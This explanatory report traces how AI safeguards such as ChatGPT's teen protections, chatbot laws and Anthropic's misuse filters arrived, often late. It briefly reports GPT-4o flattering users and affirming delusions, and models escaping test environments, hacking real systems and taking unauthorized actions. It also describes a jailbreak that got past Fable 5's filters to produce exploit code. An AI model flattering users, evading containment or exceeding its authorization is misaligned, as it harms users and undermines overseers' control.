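At the end of March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on so much personal information and did nothing to keep young children out. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy. On 25 April, it gave users everywhere a way to stop it from training on their chats. At first, users who opted out also lost their chat history, which gave them a good reason to leave training on. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April.

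In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and the new version praised bad ideas and agreed with users' delusions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later. It admitted that the update had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". Florida's lawyers later quoted this admission against the company, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. OpenAI explained that it had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so the change rewarded flattery, which OpenAI's tests before release did not measure.

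OpenAI corrected the fault quickly because anyone who used the model could see it and the company still had the old version. But the old version could flatter people too. PPC Land cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio alone is weak evidence of flattery, since many requests deserve a yes.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT about his plans for months. OpenAI promised parental controls the same day and released them on 29 September. It had probably started planning them before the lawsuit, but ChatGPT had gone almost three years without such controls, and OpenAI finished them within five weeks of being sued. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) also mentions work with the attorneys general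 of California and Delaware, who were then reviewing the company's plan to restructure. That review gave OpenAI a second reason to take their concerns about children seriously.

### How the protections for teenagers work

A parent and teenager can link their ChatGPT accounts when one sends an invitation and the other accepts. The parent can then set quiet hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off voice mode, memory or image generation, and keep the teenager's chats out of model training. Linking also tightens limits on graphic content, dangerous viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. Only the parent can lift these limits. The teenager can unlink the accounts, but the parent gets a notice.

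In September 2025 these protections were all tools for users. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky asked how many families had linked their accounts. The answer matters because fewer than 1% of teenagers used the comparable tools on Instagram, Facebook and Snapchat.

Distress alerts also require the parent's and teenager's accounts to be linked. Software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm and passes possible cases to a small team of trained reviewers. If they see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false alarms. It has said it may involve the police or emergency services if a life is in danger and it can't reach a parent. In August 2026 it announced similar alerts for eating disorders.

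Age prediction lets OpenAI protect teenagers even if their parents have done nothing. A model estimates whether a user is under 18 from the age of the account, the times of day it is active, patterns of use, topics of conversation and the age the user gave. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) states that users get the under-18 version when the model is uncertain, and that adults can leave it by proving their age through an outside company. This rule wrongly restricts more adults in order to miss fewer children, but it does not protect a child whom the model confidently classifies as an adult.

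OpenAI began placing suspected minors in the under-18 version of ChatGPT in January 2026, four months after parental controls arrived, which made some protections the default. ChatGPT for Teens extended them on 18 August. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the mode applies automatically to anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom the software estimates to be under 18. Its features include warnings before teenagers upload sensitive images and step-by-step help with homework. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reports that Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said the model shouldn't call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings.

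ChatGPT already reminded all users to take breaks during long sessions. Teenagers now get a reminder after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections*. This reminder is on by default, unlike Instagram's original Take a Break. A teenager who used ChatGPT for 29 minutes of every hour would reach only 87 minutes in any three hours, and could use it for 6 hours and 46 minutes over a 14-hour day without seeing the reminder.

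### An independent test of ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates technology for families, had advised OpenAI on its parental controls and called them a good starting point. For its report *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers sent the chatbot more than 4,000 prompts, about half in the weeks before the new mode launched and half afterwards. They rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until it was safer.

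Some of ChatGPT's protections worked. It refused explicit sexual roleplay, and its replies were about half as long as before, which may make them easier to read in a crisis. But it still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as one. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to offer one in more than a quarter of those cases.

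To check the alerts, the testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each to a parent's account and explicitly described a suicidal, self-harm or eating-disorder crisis. None of these conversations, which lasted from under five minutes to an hour, produced an alert. Tests that ran for weeks produced four. Two came before the new mode launched, arriving three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two came after the launch, and both arrived within an hour of the disclosure.

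Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. OpenAI said instead that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Both would explain why only the older accounts produced alerts, but some accounts that produced no alerts had been linked for longer than three hours, so OpenAI's explanation can't explain every case. Either way, a parent who links accounts during a crisis may wrongly assume that no alerts means the child is safe.

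Age prediction also failed in the test. Accounts registered to 19-year-olds never switched to the teenage mode, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The testers were adults using prepared prompts, so their habits may have looked less like a teenager's than a real child's would. But stating an age in a chat is about as clear a signal as a user can be expected to give.

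The homework features were easy to avoid. Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats open in a mode that gives hints instead of answers. The setting puts "@study" in front of each message, but a teenager can delete that tag. Outside that mode, a reminder about homework appeared in 91% of trials, but ChatGPT still completed all 80 assignments, up from about 80% before the launch.

The two halves of the testing ran at different times, so an update to the underlying model may have caused some of the differences. That weakens the claim that the new mode made homework help worse. It matters much less for the missing alerts, because parents relied on whatever model and settings were running at the time.

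OpenAI opposes keeping teenagers away from ChatGPT. Its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) compares doing so to making an earlier generation wait until 18 to use the internet, and reports that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. That is a strong argument that teenagers would lose something under a ban, but it doesn't show that the risk is small, since a teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework may also discuss self-harm with it.

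### Character.AI closes its chats to minors

Character.AI lets users create and talk to invented personas. It opened to the public in September 2022 and accepted teenagers. In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company. She accused it of abusing her son sexually and emotionally, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*. The company added a stricter model for teenagers in December 2024 and weekly activity reports for parents in March 2025, while more families sued.

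In November 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats, 38 months after launch and 13 months after the first of these lawsuits. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, though the lawsuits had raised the same concerns. A ban was a more natural choice for Character.AI than for OpenAI. Emotional conversation with a persona was Character.AI's main attraction and also the source of the alleged harm, whereas banning teenagers from ChatGPT would also take away help with schoolwork.

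Character.AI settled the families' cases in 2026 and filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It had large legal bills but had also spent more on running its service than it earned, so the safeguards and lawsuits don't fully explain its failure. It then tried to sell account data, including chat logs, from about 21 million users, at least 2.1 million of them minors. Forty-two attorneys general opposed the sale of users' chats and said the company had promised never to sell them, according to Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026).

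The ban prevented new open-ended chats with children, but the company still held the old ones. Facebook had the same difficulty in 2018, when it could not retrieve the data apps had already collected. On 2 December 2026, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, at more than $32 million. Character.AI's chief executive said the new owner was committed to its safety standards. If no law or settlement requires the ban, a new owner could reverse it.

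### Meta's AI characters

Meta introduced AI characters in September 2023. In October 2025 it announced that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' private chats with these characters or block particular ones. *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits* (Mills, 2026) presents the change as a response to Common Sense Media, which had rated Meta AI an unacceptable risk to teenagers that August. Also that August, Reuters revealed internal Meta guidelines that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. The Reuters story caused a much bigger outcry and is at least as likely to have prompted the change.

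The new parental controls were user tools with a 25-month lag after launch. In January 2026, shortly before its trial in New Mexico, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a new version. The suspension also protected teenagers whose parents would not have found the controls. Teenagers could still use Meta's general assistant.

### Images of real people

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released the image generator Grok Imagine in August 2025 with a "spicy" mode for sexual content. In late December, users of X began asking Grok to undress women and children in photos that others had posted, and Grok published the results on the site. In January 2026 xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. Those subscribers could still remove people's clothes in real photos, according to TechCrunch's *‘Among the worst we’ve seen’*. A payment record may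 make abusers easier to trace, but it doesn't protect the person in the picture. A few days later xAI said it would block such edits for everyone.

Common Sense Media (2026) still judged Grok unsafe for teenagers later that month, citing weak guardrails and poor identification of under-18s. The limits came about five months after the generator's launch, a far shorter delay than most on social networks. But xAI could not credibly claim ignorance of the harm, because legislators had identified it before the launch. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, note that US states had been passing laws against harmful deepfakes since 2019, and that Congress had recently made it a crime to publish sexual ones without consent.

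When OpenAI launched its video app Sora on 30 September 2025, living people had to record themselves before others could use their likeness. They could choose who had access and withdraw permission later. The app also launched with parental controls, which let a parent turn off the personalised feed, uninterrupted scrolling or direct messages. OpenAI had released parental controls for ChatGPT a day earlier, so it could use the same linked accounts for both products.

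Sora launched with a consent rule, but the rule did not cover the dead. Users soon made insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and in mid-October OpenAI blocked them at his estate's request and let other estates ask for the same. The actor Bryan Cranston's face and voice had also appeared in videos without his permission, and OpenAI said it had strengthened its protections. These changes came within three weeks of launch. Actors' unions and estates had lawyers and public attention, which most of the women in Grok's pictures lacked.

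### Labels on AI-generated content

A platform can also warn viewers that an image or video is artificial. It may ask the uploader to disclose this, or read a hidden marker that the generator placed in the file. The second method doesn't rely on the uploader's honesty, but a screenshot can remove the marker, and some generators never add one. Gao and colleagues cite research in which labels sometimes helped people recognise misleading content and sometimes reduced their trust in the content around it.

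The researchers collected the public rules of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025, about two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. The table shows how many had written each kind of rule or measure.

| Rule or measure | Platforms |
|---|---|
| Any explicit rule on AI-generated content | 27 of 40 |
| Existing content rules explicitly extended to it | 25 of 40 |
| Disclosure or labels | 18 of 40 |
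| Limits on earning money from it | 6 of 40 |
| Extra limits on posting it | 5 of 40 |
| Controls on the platform's own AI tools | 14 of the 17 with such tools |

The 13 platforms without an explicit rule may still have had some protection, because a ban on harassment covers fake pictures as well as real ones. But no older rule required labels, and more than half of these platforms had no written commitment to identify AI-generated content for viewers.

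Platforms also define AI-generated content differently. TikTok's definition covers anything AI has generated or modified, while the art site Pixiv's covers only work AI has wholly or mostly produced. An artist who used AI to repair a background might need a label on TikTok but not on Pixiv. Only nine platforms defined the term, and Gao and colleagues warn that a company's practice may differ from its written policy. When they wrote, China was the only country with nationwide rules requiring labels on AI-generated content wherever people share it publicly online.

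### Lawsuits by the states

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. The suit accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). It also names OpenAI's chief executive personally and calls ChatGPT a defective product (The Next Web, *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*). The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens with a reference to OpenAI's web page on parental controls, followed by "Not so." A safeguard added after launch can thus increase a company's legal risk if the company promises more than the safeguard delivers.

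Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October. They allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, and that the group is much smaller than the 42 who took action against Meta in 2023. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that all the incidents may date from before ChatGPT for Teens. The states answer that the current version may be no safer, and tests by Common Sense Media provide some support for this.

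Texas sued OpenAI on 23 October and asked for the most drastic remedy. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, reports that the state wants a court to make OpenAI block minors and get approval from a court-appointed evaluator before it releases any new model. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, was running for the US Senate with financial support from Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI. Texas had also taken no action over Grok's images. These facts are a reason to doubt Paxton's choice of target, but they don't affect whether the allegations are true.

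Oregon also sued OpenAI on 17 November. It seeks $2.035 billion (Duncan, *AG Rayfield Launches "Keeping Kids Safe" Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*, 2026) and stronger safeguards (OPB, *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*, 2026). At least 11 states had therefore sued by the end of November, along with dozens of private plaintiffs and the Canadian province of British Columbia.

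OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in earlier cases. It replied to the eight states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, though no system can be perfect. It also said it would work with states on rules for the whole AI industry, "not just one company". Meta made a similar appeal after its settlement. The call for industry-wide rules is reasonable, but it doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misled parents about its own product.

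These cases may be harder for OpenAI to defend than the early cases against social networks. Section 230 protects companies from liability only for content that someone else provided, and ChatGPT writes its own replies. Courts have not settled whether the protection covers those replies.

### New rules for chatbots

California's first law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users known to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. In October 2026 California enacted 13 more child-safety bills, and New York banned "unsafe" chatbot interactions with children, according to Mills. Both states' new laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI. Companies must also be able to show that they considered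 vulnerable users before deployment, which could lead them to add some safeguards before launch instead of after.

The UK's Online Safety Act did not cover some chatbots because of the way they work. In February 2026, after the outcry over Grok, the government promised to close this gap by applying the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots, according to PC Gamer's *'No platform gets a free pass'*. In June it said it would also bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexual content and require other chatbots to remove features that let children have sexually explicit conversations or roleplay.

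In July, the government announced breaks for under-18s that, unlike those suggested by OpenAI's reminders, are meant to be compulsory. DSIT has not yet decided how long or frequent they will be. Customer service chatbots will be exempt. The government is also considering banning particular chatbots that give children harmful mental-health advice. It plans to introduce the remaining regulations by July 2027, so companies have some time to make changes first and present them as voluntary.

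### Shorter lags than on social networks

ChatGPT's main protections for teenagers arrived in a quarter to a third of the time that Instagram took.

| Safeguard | Instagram | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminders | 11 years 2 months, as a user tool | Less than 2 years 10 months, for everyone |
| Parental controls | 11 years 5 months | 2 years 10 months |
| Default protections for teenagers | 10 years 9 months | 3 years 2 months |

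Several things probably shortened the wait. OpenAI could copy designs that social networks had already tried, and it already knew that parents wanted them. Lawyers and state officials had gained experience from pursuing Meta. The families who sued also had transcripts of what the chatbot had written to their children, which are easier to connect to a particular death than years of scrolling through a feed.

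The order of events fits a legal explanation well, especially at OpenAI and Character.AI. Wood is more cautious in his second study, which found that the cause of AI companies' changes was unclear and that litigation may have contributed. New laws, press reports and the companies' own research also pushed companies to add safeguards in 2025 and 2026, and the safeguards arrived too close together to separate these influences by date.

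Even when the lag is shorter, more people can go without protection if the service is larger. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, less than four years after its launch, according to Common Sense Media. A delay on a service that size affects ten times as many people as the same delay on a service with 100 million users.

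## AI safeguards built before release

ChatGPT went almost three years without parental controls, but AI companies have been much quicker to guard against people using their models for weapons and hacking. Before releasing a new model to the public, the leading developers now test it for dangerous abilities, add filters and decide who may use it.

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology filters and is open to everyone, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser filters, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply to use it.

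This arrangement, known as tiered access, began when Anthropic limited an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a handful of organisations because it judged the model too disruptive for any existing safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Some of them used it to secure important software, which gave defenders a head start on attackers. Less than three months later, on 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, the first version for the general public, with filters already in place.

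### Testing for dangerous abilities

To test safely whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, a developer can give experts a related task and judge how much the model helps. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of one such exercise from Anthropic's own test report. In a scenario involving bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. In another involving rare earths, 14 of 16 said the same. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5, a less capable model.

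No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Anthropic decided the model had not crossed the company's second threshold for biological risk.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these test reports, agreed with that decision but wanted to know what score would have crossed the threshold. Not setting that number in advance is a serious gap, because it lets a company with a product to sell interpret any result leniently. The participants' answers were also only impressions, so a comparison with teams working without the model would be better evidence.

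Hacking ability is easier to measure, because testers can check whether a model finds real flaws in software and writes code to exploit them. In August 2026 OpenAI found that its forthcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, and introduced new safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

AI models can cause harm while they are being tested, so safeguards that are ready by public launch can still come too late. In the summer of 2026, models from several companies escaped their test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the models in Anthropic's incidents were running without their usual cybersecurity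 safeguards as part of a test.

### Filters with a safety margin

The main filters on Fable are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and replies for signs of danger. They also check files and web pages that the model reads, so text the user didn't write can trigger a block. The table is based on Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

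| Type of request | What happens in Anthropic's apps |
|---|---|
| Offensive hacking, such as writing malware | An older model, Opus 4.8, takes over |
| Much of the biology that has both helpful and harmful uses, such as virology and drug design | A less capable model, Opus 5, takes over |
| Some technical work on building advanced AI models | Opus 5 takes over |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Fable gives no answer, and no other model takes over |

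Opus has its own filters and may also refuse. Users can turn off the automatic switch, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation.

Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5*, a company announcement from June 2026, calls this a safety margin. Users can sometimes trick a classifier with an unusual prompt, known as a jailbreak. If the jailbreak gets them only slightly into the blocked range, they reach tasks that were safe anyway. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards.

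At launch, Fable 5's filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Suppose a million sessions include 100 in which someone wants dangerous help, and a filter triggers in 40,000 sessions, including 99 of those 100. The filter interrupts about 400 harmless sessions for each dangerous one, but this is more tolerable because most interrupted users still get an answer from a weaker model. If each harmless interruption costs the user $1 in lost time, the filter is worth having as long as stopping a dangerous session is worth more than about $400.

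Users differ widely from this average. Someone who uses Fable for essays may never see a block, but Anthropic advises professional biologists not to rely on it for research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026, two months after launch. Social networks mostly did the opposite, starting with few restrictions and adding more under pressure.

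Anthropic had to change another limit within a day. Fable 5 launched with hidden restrictions on its use for AI research, and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Some of this work still goes to a weaker model, but users now see a notice when that happens. SafeSearch's early users similarly couldn't tell which results the filter had removed.

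### The US government's part

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the country got a de facto licensing system anyway. One reason is what happened to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

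On 12 June, three days after the two models launched, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's filters. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that eight other models, some of them much weaker, could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers no new ability. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but it named the eight models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test. It also wrote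 that government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work. A government order prompted this late safeguard, which came after a lag of 22 days. So even a product with unusually strong protection at launch needed more afterwards, at least in its regulator's view.

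Part of the problem was that nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a jailbreak on

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

The Amazon technique would score low on the first of these if Anthropic's tests were right. A shared scale would make it harder for a company to play down a serious flaw or for a government to withdraw a product over a minor one.

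OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare. A company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for 19 days has good reason to treat a voluntary framework as compulsory.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah set conditions in advance for a pilot that began on 5 October 2026, in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

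These stages are good at catching common mistakes but can easily miss rare ones. If the system made a serious mistake with one patient in 100, the chance of at least one such mistake among the first 100 patients would be 63%. At a rate of one patient in 1,000, the chance would be about 10% for the first 100 patients and 39% for the first 500. This makes the short list of treatments important, because it limits the damage from a mistake that the physician never sees.

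Medicine already had rules about who may prescribe, so Nolla needed the state's permission to start. No such rule applied to a chatbot that talks to teenagers about their problems.

### Why these safeguards came first

Biological weapons and cyberattacks could kill many people or cause enormous damage, and both were familiar dangers long before chatbots. Developers can also test a model for the relevant abilities before release. It would have been harder to test for harm from months of conversation with a flattering chatbot.

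Governments have their own interest in a model like Mythos, because attackers could use it against banks, power grids or government networks, while government defenders can use it to find flaws first. The Internet Governance Project (2026), which is sceptical of calls to pause AI, finds the growing ties between AI developers and US national security agencies potentially troublesome. A government that depends on a company's model may judge it less strictly or put its own interests before those of ordinary users.

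Developers' beliefs probably mattered too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in a November 2026 essay that he was working on the risks of AI by 2016, well before he co-founded the company. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before the June executive order. But OpenAI also gives some models to selected partners first, so Anthropic's convictions can't be the whole explanation.

These safeguards were easier to add before release because they barely affected ordinary users. In the cost model used earlier, a filter that most people never notice prevents little growth, so the company gains little by delaying it. Anthropic's changes to its filters support this explanation. When the filters got in the way of biologists and AI researchers, who are valuable customers and complain publicly, the company loosened or changed them within two months. But dangerous biology and hacking meet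 all four conditions, so these cases can't show which condition matters most.

### Disputes over voluntary commitments

A company can withdraw a safeguard that no law requires. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop developing or releasing more powerful models if they approached dangerous thresholds before adequate protections were ready. It dropped this promise in February 2026. According to PC Gamer's summary, Anthropic reasoned that pausing is pointless while everyone else races ahead. That may be true, but competition was already fierce when Anthropic made the promise, which was meant for this situation.

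In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories object that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the dropped promise. Their complaint is mainly about how fast Anthropic develops new models, so it could be correct even if Fable's misuse filters work well.

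On 30 November, Amodei (2026) answered some of his critics in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company at the front of the industry makes others more careful. For example, he says that when people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

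The essay announced two delays. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as Johnson quotes. It had also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. The release pause is the better evidence that Anthropic will hold a product back until its filters are ready. Anthropic stopped making a similar promise in February.

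Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One day's price is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that markets always punish caution.

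The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week training pause will delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. If Anthropic continued this practice, the group expects that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, several times as much as the pause. These estimates leave out any gain in security, which was one of the pause's main purposes.

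Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises the more basic objection that a company that leads the field encourages others to copy its speed as well as its safety practices, and considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. They disagree mostly about much more powerful models, so the record of Fable's filters can't settle the argument.

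Outsiders also have trouble checking decisions that a company makes case by case. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after an earlier round of pauses that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing". Anthropic has since given outside evaluators, including the research group METR, access to its models similar to what employees have. These evaluators see much more than the public does but have no power to make Anthropic wait.

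Amodei wants the law to go further by requiring risk assessments and independent testing, and by letting the government block the release, or even the training, of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes over how to use it, because nobody can yet measure the risks precisely. An early example was the dispute during the 19 days when Fable 5 was unavailable.

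## Which AI safeguards are likely to arrive late

Anthropic launched Fable with misuse filters, while ChatGPT got parental controls almost three years after its launch. Such differences help predict which of today's missing or weak AI safeguards will also arrive late.

### Four criteria

A safeguard is likely to be late if the harm it prevents

- falls on users or third parties, so the company bears little of the cost;
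- builds up slowly, so it seldom produces a single shocking event;
- is hard to attribute to one product;
- is costly to prevent, because the safeguard would make people use the product less.

Compulsive use of Instagram by teenagers meets all four criteria, and Meta agreed to a default time limit only in a court settlement almost 16 years after launch. Fraud at PayPal met hardly any of them, and the company acted within months of noticing its losses.

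The table applies the criteria to six AI safeguards.

| Safeguard | Harm falls on others? | Builds up slowly? | Hard to attribute? | Costly in lost use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks on general assistants | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Limits on adults' emotional dependence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Controls over memory and advertising | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in advertising income |
| Permissions and action logs for agents | Partly | No | Partly | Permissions yes, logs a little |
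| Disclosure of AI political advertising | Yes | Partly | Yes | A little |
| Incident reporting | Yes | No | Partly | No, but it invites lawsuits |

Protections against emotional dependence and against the use of private chats for advertising will probably take longest. Safeguards against AI agents' mistakes will probably come sooner, because people notice an emptied account immediately, and the victim may be a large business that can demand better protection.

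### Six forecasts

The forecasts cover the largest AI companies through the end of 2028. The percentages are judgements based on a small number of cases, so they could easily be ten points too high or too low.

| Safeguard | Current state | Likely trigger | Likely first form | Forecast | Wrong if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks on general assistants | ChatGPT estimates age but misses some minors | UK rules or a US court order | Default | No company checks every new user's age unless a law or court requires it (85%) | A company does so voluntarily |
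| Limits on adults' emotional dependence | Break reminders | Lawsuits over adults' deaths or delusions | Tool | No general assistant limits adults' daily use by default (85%) | One does |
| Controls over memory and advertising | Off switches for memory and for training on chats | A privacy regulator | Tool | Where no law requires consent, companies that choose adverts from chats offer an opt-out instead of asking first (80%) | A leading assistant asks first |
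| Permissions and action logs for agents | Frequent prompts and scattered logs | Demands from large customers after a costly incident | Default for businesses, tool for consumers | Businesses get complete logs by default before consumers do (70%) | Consumers get them first |
| Disclosure of AI political advertising | Many platforms had no labelling rule in 2025 | A deceptive advert in a close race | Tool: a box the advertiser ticks | In the 2028 US election, most labels still depend on the advertiser's honesty (75%) | Platforms detect and label most such adverts themselves |
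| Incident reporting | Press reports, voluntary disclosures and a few legal duties | An accident with many victims | Default: a duty on companies | No major government requires reports of near misses across the industry before such an accident (65%) | One does |

ChatGPT already estimates its users' ages, but it lacks a check that works on a child who types an adult's birthday. A face scan or document check at sign-up would catch more of these children but would put off adults, especially those with private questions about their health. Pressure to add such a check is likely to come from the UK's planned chatbot rules and from Texas's lawsuit, which asks a court to keep minors off ChatGPT. European law may add less pressure. Posos Devrani notes that the EU's AI Act does not presume that a system is high-risk just because children are likely to use it.

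Adults who talk to a chatbot for hours may have been lonely beforehand, so it is hard to show that the chatbot harmed them. Lawmakers are also more reluctant to restrict adults than children, with some reason, because an isolated person may value the conversations. A company can train its model to encourage less dependence, but outsiders would struggle to verify this. The most likely first step is more reminders and optional usage reports, since the largest platforms have recently favoured user tools in child safety too.

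An assistant that remembers months of conversation may hold details of a user's illnesses, debts and relationships. Apple's tracking prompt covers tracking across other companies' apps and websites, so it wouldn't apply if the company that runs the assistant used those chats to choose its own adverts. Far more iPhone users refused tracking once apps had to ask, so a company that earns money from personalised adverts has good reason to prefer an opt-out to a prompt.

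Labelling AI-generated material in political adverts would cost platforms little, but neither the platform nor the campaign gains much from it. The campaign may not want viewers to know that a scene is artificial, and the platform is paid either way. More than half of the platforms that Gao and colleagues studied in 2025 had no written rule on labelling AI-generated content. Public interest will probably fade until the next campaign, so new rules are more likely in 2028 than in 2027.

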